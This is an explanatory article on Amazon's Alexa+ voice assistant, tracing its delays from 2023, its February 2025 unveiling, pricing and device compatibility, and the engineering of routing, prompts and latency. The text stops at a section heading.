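# Alexa+ early access: from the February 2025 unveiling to US general availability in February 2026

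## Alexa before the rebuild, and the delays of 2023 to early 2025

Alexa+ is Amazon's voice assistant for the home. People talk to it mostly through Amazon's Echo smart speakers, and it can answer questions, play music, switch lights on and off and make bookings, for example at restaurants. It runs on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon unveiled it in New York on 26 February 2025. The early access period ran from 31 March 2025, when Amazon began letting in US customers by invitation, to 4 February 2026, when it opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States.

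Alexa+ is a rebuild of the original Alexa, which Amazon launched in November 2014 with the first Echo. Amazon showed a language-model version on stage in September 2023, then repeatedly missed its target dates over the next 17 months. The delays occurred partly because the features people used every day depended on the original Alexa's design, which a language model does not share.

### How the original Alexa worked

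Software on an Echo monitors the microphone for a wake word, normally "Alexa". Once it detects the word, the device sends the sound that follows to Amazon's servers, where a speech-recognition program turns it into text. Another program compares the text with a fixed list of intents, which are the things the assistant can do, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Most intents have blanks to fill. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matches the timer intent, with "ten minutes" in the blank for duration. Code that an engineer wrote for the matching intent then carries out the request or looks up an answer that somebody prepared in advance, and a synthetic voice reads out the result.

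Before the rebuild, Alexa ran on a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). It took its spoken replies ready-made from a database, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025).

This suits short commands well. Engineers can test every intent on the list, and the same words lead to the same action each time. Engineers call such a system deterministic, and the Association for Advancing Automation (2026) applies the term to the old Alexa in its introduction to an interview with Amazon's Daniel Rausch. The system also responds quickly because it doesn't compose sentences from scratch.

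Alexa struggled with requests that did not fit its list of commands, such as "I can't see, turn it all on", which names neither a device nor a command. MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today's AI* (2019) reported that a follow-up question, or even a misplaced "umm", could throw Alexa off. Rohit Prasad, who led the scientific work on Alexa's AI, told the magazine that ordinary speech relies on knowledge the listener already has, and that a machine would need reasoning and context to follow it. Smart-home control had the same limits four years later. In the live record of its September 2023 product event, Amazon (2023) described it as "transactional": owners had to know the exact name of each device and make several requests to control several devices. Millions of customers had more than 20 smart-home devices.

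### What a language model adds, and what it puts at risk

A large language model, or LLM, is a system trained on large amounts of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Nobody has to list the possible requests in advance. The model can handle loose phrasing, and it can answer follow-up questions because the text it is continuing includes the earlier conversation.

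Taking action is a bigger part of the job for a home assistant than for a chatbot in a browser. To switch on a lamp or book a table, one program sends a request to another through an API, a defined way for programs to make requests. An API accepts only exact requests, with the right command for the right device. The original Alexa's hand-written code produced these identically every time, but a language model has to compose them. In its September 2023 announcement, Amazon listed this among the "unsolved challenges" of language models. A machine-learning scientist who had left the company told Goldman, "It's not consistent enough, it hallucinates, gets things wrong."

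A hallucination is a false statement or an invented object that a language model presents as real. Prasad told Albergotti (2023), a reporter at Semafor, that hallucinations are common because the models "are built on a token predictor", a token being a small piece of text. The model predicts a plausible continuation, which may not be true. In a home, such an error can operate the wrong device. David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices and services, gave the example of a child who asks for the living room light and gets the garage light instead; Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* records his view that nobody would keep using such an assistant for long. Amazon's remedy was to supply the model with facts about the household, which Prasad called grounding. If someone remarks that it is hot, an ungrounded model may suggest a trip to the beach, whereas one supplied with the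 fact that the home has a networked thermostat should offer to lower the temperature.

The other hazard is latency, the delay between the end of a request and the response. A language model needs time to generate an answer, and each API call adds more. On a screen, the user can watch the words appear, but a speaker is silent while it computes. People used to an Echo that switched off the lights at once would notice the delay.

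### The demonstration of September 2023

Limp presented the first language-model Alexa on 20 September 2023 at Amazon's second headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. He opened with "Alexa, let's chat" and did not need the wake word after that. He asked about his favourite football team, Vanderbilt University's, and then asked Alexa for its own favourite. Alexa replied that it came from Seattle and therefore supported the Seahawks. Several times Limp turned to address the audience and then resumed the conversation. He also had Alexa write a message reminding his friends to watch the next Vanderbilt game, and send it to his phone.

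Amazon described the exchange as "conversational and fast". A journalist in the room was also impressed, but TechRadar's *The next Alexa will probably blow your mind* reports that Limp had to repeat himself a few times before he got a response, which Amazon's account doesn't mention.

The demonstration ran on a new model that Amazon had built specifically for voice. Speech recognition still turned sound into text, the model produced a reply or an action, and a speech synthesiser read replies aloud. Prasad said that Amazon was developing a single model to handle sound from end to end. Amazon promised connections to hundreds of thousands of devices and services, and routines that customers could set up by voice alone, such as announcing bedtime, dimming the upstairs lights and turning on the porch light at nine every weeknight. The company also said that it had worked on reducing latency "so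 conversations flow naturally, without pause", a claim that later proved too optimistic.

Amazon called this an "early preview" and said in its written announcement that a free preview would come to the United States "soon". Limp was more definite in an interview the same day, saying that anybody with an Echo would be offered it "by the end of the year". On stage, he had said that this included even the first Echo, from 2014. An interview in The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Is Set To Supercharge Alexa With Generative AI*, gave the timing as "in the coming months". Customers could register their interest by saying "Alexa, let's chat" to their speakers.

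Amazon never released the general preview. A spokesperson told Goldman in June 2024 that small groups of customers had been trying the feature "on an ongoing basis". Android Authority, citing a January 2024 Business Insider report, put the number of outside testers at 15,000, which is very small compared with the hundreds of millions of devices Amazon had sold. The trial had stopped by the autumn of 2024. T3 reported that anyone who said "let's chat" was told the function was no longer available.

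### What former employees blamed

The fullest explanation of the delay comes from Goldman, who interviewed more than a dozen former employees for Fortune in the spring of 2024. They insisted the September event had been only a demonstration. One said the new Alexa "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", the internal conditions for a release. They attributed the delay to problems with data, chips, priorities and organisation.

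The shortage of data resulted from the old design. For nine years customers had given their speakers short commands, so Amazon's enormous stock of recordings contained very little real conversation, and the team had to generate artificial dialogues for training. A research scientist who had worked on the model said that it had been trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. For fine-tuning, the later stage in which engineers adapt a trained model to particular tasks, Amazon had about a million examples and considered only half of them good, while Meta had used ten million.

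Two former employees said the team lacked the latest Nvidia processors that OpenAI, Meta and Google had in large numbers. Several former employees said Alexa had been a lower priority than AWS, Amazon's profitable cloud-computing business, which wanted its own generative AI products to sell. They also said privacy concerns and internal politics had kept them from using Claude, the model made by Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon had invested $4 billion.

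The most instructive complaint is that the company's structure damaged the model itself. Alexa was split into large divisions for the home, music, shopping and so on, each with its own leadership and accuracy targets. Each wanted to fine-tune the shared model on its own data. When the music division trained the model on song requests after the home division had improved its handling of lights and thermostats, the model got worse at the home tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which later training degrades what a model learned earlier. One scientist compared tuning a single model for twelve divisions to a lottery.

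A former manager had concluded that Amazon would need to run two complete systems side by side for a while, one for the old functions and one for conversation. Management was unreceptive, and when he lost his job in November 2023, it was still telling staff to "burn the bridge" with the old Alexa and work only on the new one.

Amazon disputed much of this. Its spokesperson called the former employees' information "dated", denied that Alexa had been a low priority, and said the claim about Claude and privacy was false, though she declined to give evidence of how the new Alexa was using Claude. She added that Amazon had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. That may well be true, but the complaint was about how many of the newest chips the Alexa team could get.

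The former employees spoke anonymously, and many had left partly because they had lost faith in the project, so their account was likely to be gloomy. Some had also been gone for months by June 2024. However, later events tend to support what they said about the quality of the custom model. Prasad had described it to VentureBeat in 2023 as a "massive", state-of-the-art system, while the former employees called it far from state-of-the-art. By February 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted, Amazon appeared to have moved from one custom model to a mix of several. The specific figures on training data are harder to judge because they rest largely on one scientist's word.

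### Half a billion devices and little revenue

The original Alexa was losing money, so Amazon could hardly drop the project. Reuters wrote, in a report TechCentral carried on the day of the 2023 event, that Amazon had found no consistent way to make the assistant profitable in nine years. Goldman wrote that the division reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. Amazon had hoped that people would shop by voice, but few did. Day and Gurman described a user base that mostly treated Alexa as "a kitchen timer and trivia machine". Amazon curbed hiring in the division and then laid off thousands.

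Amazon and its partners had sold about 500 million Alexa devices by late 2024. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that there were "a couple of hundred million active endpoints" (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon’s CEO dropped a big hint about how a new AI version*). Internal documents from the same year put 3.8 million people at nearly 10% of active Echo users, which implies a total of roughly 40 million, still a large market for the subscription Amazon was planning. Reuters' *Amazon mulls $5 to $10 monthly price tag for unprofitable Alexa service* reported the proposed fee in June 2024. Bank of America warned that further cuts might follow if the paid version flopped (Daniel, 2024, *Amazon’s money-bleeding Alexa division could face more cuts*).

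Panos Panay, who had run Microsoft's Surface line of computers, inherited both the losses and the unfinished product. Bloomberg reported his move to Amazon in September 2023. On the day of the demonstration, an interviewer asked Limp whether Panay would succeed him. Limp confirmed only that he was retiring by the end of the year, which was also the deadline he had just given for the free preview. Panay did take over the devices and services unit. In October 2024 he told Fortune that he would introduce the new Alexa with words like "emotion" and "connection", but he did not give a date.

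### The missed dates of 2024

Jassy had tried an early version in 2023. Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that he quizzed it on sports and it made up the score of a recent game. Executives still thought the prototype was good enough to continue and that their engineers could have a test version ready by early 2024.

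Day and Gurman put the delay at about a year. Some early testers found the new Alexa worse than ChatGPT, and others complained that it droned on. In internal tests, the switch to generative AI caused some Alexa-powered gadgets to stop working. Engadget, citing The Verge, reported that the new version was more likely than the old one to fail at setting a timer or operating a light. This was surely the most awkward finding, because people had bought the speaker for those tasks.

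Business Insider's January report had given 30 June 2024 as the release date for a paid service. Amazon also planned to unveil the assistant on 17 October, but showed new Kindle e-readers that day instead. In November Fortune obtained more than a dozen pages of internal documents, written between August and early November. Del Rey (2024), in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, found that at least three target dates for a public announcement in 2024 had passed, the last of them 14 November.

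The documents are the best evidence of the product's state at that point, since employees wrote them for each other and not for the press. They wrote that month that "latency remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements," more than a year after Amazon had advertised conversation without pauses. Testers gave the new Alexa an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. Some older Echo models would not run it, despite what Limp had said about the 2014 device, and the 3.8 million people who used them would have to buy a new one. Only about 300 Skills, the app-like add-ons that outside companies supply, would be available at launch, compared with some 100,000 on the original Alexa. Employees feared that people would resent paying a subscription for less than they already had.

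Del Rey cautioned that the papers were a snapshot and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the faults. Lauren Raemhild, an Amazon spokesperson, said that some of the plans in them did not match what customers would eventually get, but would not specify which. She also said that Amazon could not simply lay a new model on top of the old service, because language models are good at conversation but much less good at carrying out actions reliably. Prasad described similar obstacles to the Financial Times. Tech.co's *Amazon Explains Why AI Alexa Isn’t Ready, Despite Years of Development* summarises them as hallucinations, latency and efficiency.

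By then the target had moved into 2025, and Amazon eventually invited the press to New York for 26 February. On 14 February, the Washington Post reported one more delay. Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s AI-enhanced Alexa reportedly delayed again* says that, according to internal messages, the public release had slipped by about a month from its February date. An Amazon employee told the newspaper that customers would not get the new Alexa until "March 31 or later", partly because it had given wrong answers to test questions at a recent meeting. Internal documents supported the new date, but the reason came from one unnamed person, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers* makes clear. The reason is still believable, because testers had complained of wrong answers for more than a year. The employee said that Amazon did not want to risk customers' trust in a ten-year-old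 brand on an unreliable product. The company kept the date of the New York event.

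## The unveiling of 26 February 2025: what Amazon promised

Amazon held the event at Spring Studios in Manhattan, in a room for about 100 people. It did not stream the event, so anyone outside had to rely on Amazon's own running log and journalists' live reports. Andy Jassy opened with a survey of the company's AI projects, and TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa event as it happened* (2025) complained that ten minutes in he was still mostly talking about things other than Alexa. When he got to it, he said he had been using the new version for several weeks. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*, quotes him as calling it "really remarkable".

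Panos Panay presented the product. He said that customers had more than 600 million Alexa devices and had used Alexa 20% more in 2024 than in 2023. He also admitted that the assistant often failed people, and blamed the technology available until then. He said chatbots alone were not the answer, because most of them could not complete a task. "It won't order your groceries," he said of such a system, according to a Tom's Guide editor who attended (Prospero, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Plus event*). Panay shared the stage with Mara Segal, a director in the Alexa team, and Daniel Rausch, the vice president for Alexa and Echo. The presentation lasted about 70 minutes.

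### Films and live demonstrations

Panay first played a film in which Alexa booked concert tickets and a restaurant, and texted a babysitter. He then told the audience that everything from there on was "fully live", according to Engadget's *Amazon Alexa+ event liveblog*.

| Presenter | Tasks | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Panay | Concert tickets, restaurant booking, message to a babysitter | Film |
| Panay | Conversation, pizza recommendations, music in different parts of the room, a film scene, security-camera footage | Live |
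| Segal | Questions about stored documents, calendar entries, reminders | Live |
| Segal | Stories and questions for children | Film |
| Rausch | Baseball news and a ticket-price alert, dinner and a ride, oven repair, an AI-generated song | Live |
| Rausch | Grocery order | Live preview of a future feature |

The day after the event, Panay told Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, that he thought the children's part was the only product video (full transcript in *Amazon's Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa's AI overhaul*). He left out the opening film. Later in the event, Rausch booked a restaurant live, but the liveblogs don't mention anyone buying tickets or messaging a babysitter live.

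Panay's own demonstration focused mostly on casually worded requests. He told Alexa that he was giving a presentation and asked what could go wrong, and it joked that Murphy's Law was sharpening its pencil. He asked for pizza nearby, then mentioned that his son preferred Joe's, and Alexa connected the remark to his request. Next he asked for the Bradley Cooper duet. Alexa identified "Shallow", played it, and moved it to the speakers on the right of the room and then to the television. Panay told Patel that he had deliberately varied his verbs, asking to "move" the music, to "hear" it and to have it brought to him. This was a fair test of how much Alexa still relied on fixed commands, but he worried that the audience had missed the point.

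Several of these tricks depended on other Amazon products. Alexa used Prime Video to jump to the scene in *A Star Is Born* where the song occurs. When Panay asked whether anyone had walked his dog, Alexa found clips from his Ring cameras, a kind of search that requires a paid Ring subscription. Amazon's shop was largely absent because Panay thought a shopping demonstration would have become "a meme".

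Segal had given Alexa her homeowners' association's rules in advance. She asked whether she could install solar panels, and Alexa answered that she could if they were not visible from the front. It also put her daughter's football practices in the calendar and set a reminder about snacks. Rausch, a Red Sox supporter, asked about the team's new players and then had Alexa watch for tickets to a Yankees game for under $200.

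The live sections had small faults. The film scene took two attempts, and Engadget noted that Alexa+ began talking a few times before the presenter had finished. This is a natural risk for an assistant that no longer waits for its wake word and has to judge when a person has finished speaking. Otherwise, TechRadar found the demonstration a lot smoother than the one in 2023, and its reporter in the room called the responses speedy. The speed was notable because Amazon employees had still described latency as a critical problem in November. But the presenters had chosen the requests, and Amazon had set up the equipment.

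Nobody at the unveiling showed Alexa+ setting a timer, an everyday task at which earlier test versions had reportedly done worse than the old Alexa. Panay told Patel that the new Alexa could hear "I'm making a ramen egg" and set a timer for eight minutes, but that he had left this out because he "didn't want the timer headline".

### From a broken oven to a repair request

In the most ambitious demonstration, Rausch said, "Alexa, my Miele oven isn't working," and asked it to get someone out to the house. He did not name an app, a repair company or a time.

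Alexa+ first had to work out that Rausch needed an appliance repairer. It listed repair businesses on the screen, and he picked one. It then went to Thumbtack, an online marketplace for tradespeople and other local services, using the website rather than an API. Patel said the software looked at the site, clicked around and read the results back, much as a person would in a browser. Alexa+ confirmed the appointment details with Rausch. Amazon (2025), in its log of the event, described the last step as sending the request to the provider "to complete the service appointment booking behind the scenes". Rausch boasted that a true agent, meaning software that carries out a task by itself, does not need babysitting in an open browser tab.

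A few minutes earlier, Rausch had used the other method, APIs, to book a table through OpenTable and an Uber to bring a friend from the airport. Alexa+ exchanged requests with both companies, estimated the fare and prepared a text to the friend. Rausch confirmed by saying "book it". Using an API is more dependable than using a website, because websites are designed for people. Patel asked why Amazon would use the website at all if it had Thumbtack's permission. Panay answered that an API makes work for the partner, which some partners don't want.

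Patel's more serious doubt about the oven was that a repairer might only advertise on Thumbtack and take bookings and payments elsewhere, so Alexa could find the business but not book or pay for the repair. Panay conceded that getting almost to the end was "not that hard" and that authorisation and payment were the trickiest part. A customer without a linked Thumbtack account would have to scan a code and connect one first. Patel also said the feature "wasn't quite ready yet", and Panay did not correct him. The published accounts of the demonstration end with the request. A confirmed visit from a repairer would have been much better evidence that the system could do what Rausch said.

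### The launch partners

Amazon presented Alexa+ as a hub for other companies' services, and the list it gave out was long:

- **Food, bookings and travel:** Grubhub, OpenTable, Ticketmaster, Yelp, Thumbtack, Vagaro, Fodor's, Tripadvisor and Uber, along with Amazon's own Whole Foods Market and Amazon Fresh.
- **Music and television:** Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Tidal, Netflix, Disney+, Hulu and Max.
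- **News and information:** the Associated Press, Reuters, Time, USA Today, Politico and the Washington Post, among others.
- **Devices and other names:** Sonos, Samsung, Xbox, Dyson and NASA.

TechRadar counted itself among the information partners, which may have biased its praise. The language models came from Amazon's Nova family and from Anthropic. Suno, an AI music company, supplied the song Rausch requested, a reluctant country love song about a bodega cat. Engadget's *Everything announced at Amazon's Alexa+ AI event* (2025) noted that record labels had sued Suno for training on their music.

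Amazon also spoke of "tens of thousands" of partners. *Amazon's new Alexa+ may be its last, best chance to catch up* (Lazzaro, 2025) gives the phrase as "tens of thousands of services and devices", so the figure includes products such as light bulbs. Amazon's log mentions only hundreds of APIs, while Panay spoke of thousands the next day. Panay also said that products which already worked with Alexa would work with Alexa+ without new code from their makers, so much of the total was probably existing compatible devices. The number of outside services that could complete a booking or an order was surely far smaller.

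Partners also had a reason to hesitate. Patel argued that if people just ask Alexa for food, the delivery companies become interchangeable, because they can't show ads to software or sell it a subscription, and Alexa decides who gets the order. Panay replied that customers have preferences and would get a choice, and that partners would still have the customer's details. He would not discuss the terms of the deals, so it is hard to say how well his reply answers the objection.

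### Who was allowed to speak to Alexa+

After the presentation, Amazon led the journalists to a demonstration area. They had hoped to try the assistant but mostly could not. The Verge (2025) reported that there were six rooms, one with a Fire TV and the others with the 21-inch Echo Show, and that Amazon's representatives were running every demonstration. Patterson (2025) wrote in PCWorld that visitors could see and hear the new Alexa "but not participate". Engadget's team watched executives order groceries and book restaurants, but saw little that the presentation had not already covered.

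At least two reporters spoke briefly with Alexa+ themselves. In *Hands-on with Alexa Plus in the smart home*, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, describes asking it to dim the lights and make the room a little warmer. It did both, raising the thermostat by two degrees, and a Roomba started up when she asked it to vacuum the floor. When she said she had trouble waking up, Alexa+ and she worked out a morning routine with an alarm, a Taylor Swift song and adjusted lights. She added that this was a fairly simple case, since few devices were connected to the Echo Show. Lance Ulanoff writes in TechRadar's *Up close with Alexa Plus* that he asked for a dinner for vegetarians who like meat-like products, and that Alexa+ still remembered the restriction when he asked for side dishes.

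These exchanges are the only independent tests from that day. They went well, but they were brief and took place in rooms that Amazon had prepared. In her later analysis for The Verge, *With Alexa Plus, Amazon finally reinvents its best product*, Tuohy (2025) described the demonstrations she saw as "very much on the rails, even though they were happening live", and called the new Alexa "still just a promise".

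### A $19.99 service inside a $14.99 membership

Panay left the price until the end. Alexa+ would cost $19.99 a month, and members of Prime would get it at no extra charge.

Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year at the time, according to TechRadar's *Alexa Plus subscription pricing confirmed*. Alexa+ alone would therefore cost $5 a month more than Prime, which included Alexa+ along with fast deliveries and the video library. Compared with Prime's annual rate, the difference was about $100 a year. 9to5Google's *Amazon’s ‘Alexa+’ is a $20/month upgrade unless you have Prime* called the arrangement "a head-scratcher".

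The $19.99 price makes more sense as a way of selling Prime. Patel asked whether the membership was subsidising the assistant. Panay first said that he didn't understand the question, then acknowledged that Alexa+ cost more to run because each request can involve several models. He expected Amazon's own Trainium2 chips to bring the cost down, but never said whether membership fees would cover it. He argued that Alexa+ works better for someone who already has Amazon's music, video, photo storage and shopping, and said openly that "we want people on Prime". Anyone tempted by the assistant had an obvious reason to join, and existing members had one more reason to stay. Amazon also used the price to suggest to members what the new benefit was worth.

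The price solved one problem that Amazon employees had foreseen in 2024, that customers would resent a new subscription. In a poll on Reddit's Alexa forum, which TechRadar cited on the morning of the event, 12% of respondents said they would pay $5 a month, 7% would pay $10, and most would pay nothing. Respondents to such polls are hardly typical, but $19.99 was twice the top of the range that Reuters had reported, and few customers would have accepted it as an extra charge.

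This solution meant that Alexa+ would bring in little money directly. Panay agreed with Patel's suggestion that a great many Alexa owners already had Prime. With the division already losing money, the return would have to come from new memberships, more shopping or a higher Prime fee. Engadget and Prospero immediately wondered whether Amazon would raise the fee.

### Early access, and which Echo owners came first

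Early access was free for everyone Amazon admitted, with or without Prime, and Amazon did not begin charging until February 2026. The Verge reported that early access would start in late March, which matched the date leaked to the Washington Post. Amazon would then admit more people in waves over the following months. It would notify customers by email and on their devices, and they would have to opt in. The offer covered only the United States.

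Households with an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21 had priority for early access. The numbers are approximate screen sizes in inches, and the smaller Echo Show 5 did not qualify. One qualifying device was enough for the whole home. Panay told Patel that a family with five ordinary Echoes could buy a screen and "it'll light up your whole house". People could also use Alexa+ through a new phone app and the website Alexa.com.

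Panay said Amazon was starting with screens because they offered the best experience. Amazon's representatives were more informative, telling Prospero that the company had designed Alexa+ for voice and visuals together and still had to work out how to deliver it by voice alone. This was notable because Alexa began on a speaker without a screen. It also fits the demonstrations, in which Alexa+ often showed its answers on a display, as with the list of oven repairers. Engadget had wondered how comfortable that task would be without a screen.

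On stage, Panay said that Alexa+ would eventually work on "almost every" Alexa device Amazon had shipped. Amazon's list of exceptions had seven models:

- Echo (first generation)
- Echo Dot (first generation)
- Echo Plus (first generation)
- Echo Tap
- Echo Spot (first generation)
- Echo Show (first generation)
- Echo Show (second generation)

Kristy Schmidt, an Amazon spokesperson, confirmed to The Verge that the list was complete. The devices on it would keep the original Alexa. They included the first Echo, despite Limp's 2023 promise. A later Amazon help page, *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*, adds the second-generation Echo and omits the Echo Plus. Alexa+ was also unavailable at first on other companies' products with Alexa built in, such as the Sonos Era 100 speaker, and on Amazon's household robot, Astro. Amazon told Prospero that it hoped to add these later.

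### No new hardware, and an unfinished product

Journalists had expected new Echo devices. Under Limp, Amazon had used these events to launch dozens of gadgets at a time, including an Alexa microwave, but the speakers and screens that filled the stage in New York were all existing models.

Panay told Patel that the omission was deliberate. "We were never going to announce hardware," he said. Amazon first had to "reset Alexa for the world", and the devices would follow once the assistant was right. He also wanted to make fewer products and better ones. He said the decision raised the stakes, because a presenter whose software fails can usually show the hardware instead, and he called the event the riskiest he had ever done. Tuohy thought the decision was "exactly the right move" after a decade in which, in her view, Amazon had spent too much on cheap devices while the core technology stagnated.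 Jassy said soon afterwards that "beautiful hardware" would arrive in the autumn.

In its log, Amazon advised people without a qualifying Echo Show to buy one that day if they wanted to be among the first to get Alexa+. When asked whether Alexa+ would lead to a round of purchases, Panay said, "I hope so."

The conversation with Patel also helps explain why Amazon kept the event date after the release had slipped. When Panay decided to go ahead, his staff objected that the product was "not 100% done". He overruled them, and once the invitations had gone out he regarded the decision as irreversible. He expected most features to be ready when early access began and a few to come later. Amazon similarly warned in a footnote on its Alexa+ web page that some of the features shown there were still in development. The event therefore mixed features customers would get within weeks with features that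 had no release date. Viewers could not easily tell them apart, except for the grocery order, which Rausch introduced as a future feature.

According to Goldman, Amazon did not comment on data privacy or safety at the event. Tuohy raised safety with Panay because a language model would have access to people's ovens and door locks. Panay said he did not fear hallucinations in customers' homes and that Amazon would hold back any feature until it was certain to work. He also told her, "I can't say there isn't going to be risk."

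## How Alexa+ works, and why speed and accuracy were hard to get together

Panay's assurances about safety came with little technical detail. Amazon gave its fullest account of how Alexa+ works in December 2025 at AWS re:Invent, its annual cloud-computing conference. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and Luu Tran, one of the engineers, explained what had gone wrong during the rebuild and how the team dealt with it. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Its wording isn't fully reliable. An earlier version from Kazuya has a camera pointing at a "football field", while the later one has a dog's food bowl. The two versions almost always agree on the technical points.

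Tran talked mostly about failures, which makes the talk more informative than the usual company presentation, but it contains hardly any measurements. Amazon has not disclosed how often Alexa+ picks the right action or how long customers wait for a response.

### One request, step by step

On working days, someone comes by to feed Rupanagudi's golden retriever, Daisy, whose bowl is in view of a Ring camera. Rupanagudi asked Alexa+, roughly, "Let me know if Daisy is not fed by noon," and now gets a notification on any day the feeder doesn't come. The request doesn't mention a camera or an app, so the system has to work out that it needs them.

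Alexa+ starts with speech recognition, as the original Alexa did. It then adds facts about the household, such as Daisy's breed and the cameras in the home, and passes everything to a language model, which chooses an expert, a step called routing. "Expert" is Amazon's name for a bundle of systems, APIs and instructions that handles one kind of task, such as music or reminders. For Daisy, the notification, reminder and calendar experts are all plausible. Tran thought this was probably the most important and most difficult choice, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake in routing. If the model picks the calendar expert, for example, the later steps may create a valid calendar entry but do nothing about the dog.

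Next the model chooses one of the expert's APIs, such as the one that creates a reminder, and fills in the parameters, which are the blanks in an API request. Tran listed the time, the conditions, the frequency, the recipient and the wording of the message. The person states some of these values, and the system has to find or infer the others. Panay said in an interview carried by TechYes' *Amazon alexa plus panos panay interview* that even a timer took work at this step, because the engineers had to connect its API to the model without causing hallucinations. When someone only mentions what they are cooking, the model has to choose the timer's length, which the customer used to supply, and it can get it wrong.

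Once the blanks are filled in, the software calls the API and Alexa+ confirms the arrangement aloud. Rupanagudi allowed "a couple of seconds max" for all of this. The camera monitoring happens later and has no such deadline. Every day the system has to check whether Daisy, a cream-coloured golden retriever, has eaten before noon, and send a notification if it doesn't see her eating. Neither speaker explained what software recognises Daisy or how often it fails to recognise her.

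Some requests need two experts. Panay told Patel that he had asked for a slideshow of his photos of Mary with music. He said the photos expert found the pictures and called the music expert, which chose a playlist, all in under two seconds. He also described an extra first step in which one model chooses which other model should handle the request. The real chain can therefore be longer than the one Tran described.

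### How small errors add up

Tran said that errors compound along the way. Suppose a request needs four choices: the expert, the API, the parameters and their values. Suppose also that the model gets each one right 95% of the time, provided that the earlier ones were right. The chance of getting all four right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so nearly one request in five fails. At 99% for each choice, the result is about 96%, or one failure in 25. These percentages are only illustrations, since Amazon has published none. A household that made 20 such requests a day would see about four failures a day in the first case and slightly less than one in the second. For 99% of requests to succeed, each choice would have to be right about 99.75% of the time.

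The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because Alexa+ can ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Panay gave the example of someone who says "turn on that light" and hears "which light?" in reply. But asking takes time, and people soon tire of answering questions just to turn on a light.

### Why more instructions made the model worse

A language model's prompt is the text it receives. For Alexa+, this includes standing instructions, descriptions of the experts, facts about the household and the request. Tran's team began by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the API call it should produce. The examples helped, especially with the weaker models then available. The engineers added another whenever they found a bug, and after a while accuracy fell.

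Tran gave several reasons. The model began to follow examples too closely. For instance, if most of the examples beginning "let me know" led to ordinary reminders, it might remind Rupanagudi at noon to feed Daisy without checking whether somebody already had. A long prompt also makes the model more likely to miss the part that matters, and examples that fixed different bugs could contradict each other.

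Facts about the home caused the same trouble. The model needs a list of the lights in the house when someone says "turn on the lights", but the same list lowers accuracy when someone says "play some music". A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so irrelevant lamps with names like "kitchen" and "bedroom" can influence which speaker it chooses. The engineers kept fixing one area and damaging another, which Tran compared to squeezing a balloon.

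The former employees who spoke to Goldman in 2024 had described a similar conflict between music and the home. Tran's account makes their complaint more credible, although the problem Tran described came from prompts rather than training. Prompts are easier to fix because engineers can change the text for each request, whereas all of a model's training affects every request.

The team removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that their purpose was clear without any. Tran said that if an API is named "create reminder", an instruction to use it for creating reminders does harm. But if the team left out too much, a model might act as if a house with 5 speakers had 67, and send the music to one that doesn't exist. Amazon's engineers use the term "context engineering" for selecting what information to give the model. They learned by trial and error which device lists and past conversations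 to include, and what they could summarise.

### Delay, and the methods engineers already knew

Tran said that when accuracy was where the team wanted it, "everything was so slow". Slowness and cost reportedly held back the rollout in the spring of 2025, and testers were still complaining of delays that summer.

The engineers first tried three methods that are common in large online services. One was to make API calls in parallel. If the Daisy request needs both a list of cameras and Rupanagudi's notification settings, the software can request them at the same time. In a made-up example where the two calls take 300 and 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the wait falls from 500 milliseconds to 300. This doesn't help when one call needs the result of another.

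Streaming means starting work before the person has finished speaking. From the words "let me know when", the system can infer that it will probably need the reminder expert, so it can begin to prepare it while Rupanagudi is still talking about Daisy. Prefetching starts even earlier, as soon as Alexa+ detects its wake word. The system looks up the device, its time zone and the customer's account, so those details are ready if the customer asks about the weather.

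Tran said that the team quickly exhausted these methods. They save time outside the language model, but most of the delay was in the model itself. Engineers call one run of the model, from input to finished output, an inference cycle. A request that needs several choices may need several cycles, and each must finish before the next begins.

### Why output takes longer than input

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. All the tokens of a prompt are available at the start, so the computer can process them largely in parallel. The model has to produce its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. It adds each token to the text and runs again to produce the next. A prompt of 2,000 tokens may need only one pass through the model, while a reply of 50 tokens needs about 50.

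Tran said that in the models Amazon used, generating an output token took "multiple orders of magnitude" longer than processing an input token, which means at least a hundred times as long. Tran gave no measurements, and the ratio varies with the model and the hardware. The team trimmed both input and output but focused most on output.

One easy way to cut output was to switch off chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Given Daisy's request, the model might write that the customer wants an alert, that the reminder expert looks suitable and that it should now find the right API. Writing this out can make the final choice more accurate and lets engineers see where a mistake began, but each word delays the reply. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, 150 tokens of reasoning would take 1.5 seconds, which is most of what Rupanagudi allowed for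 the whole request.

Amazon therefore used written-out reasoning during development but not in the live system. Of the team's decisions, this one most clearly gave up possible accuracy for speed. Tran didn't say how much accuracy the system lost.

### Reusing and shortening the prompt

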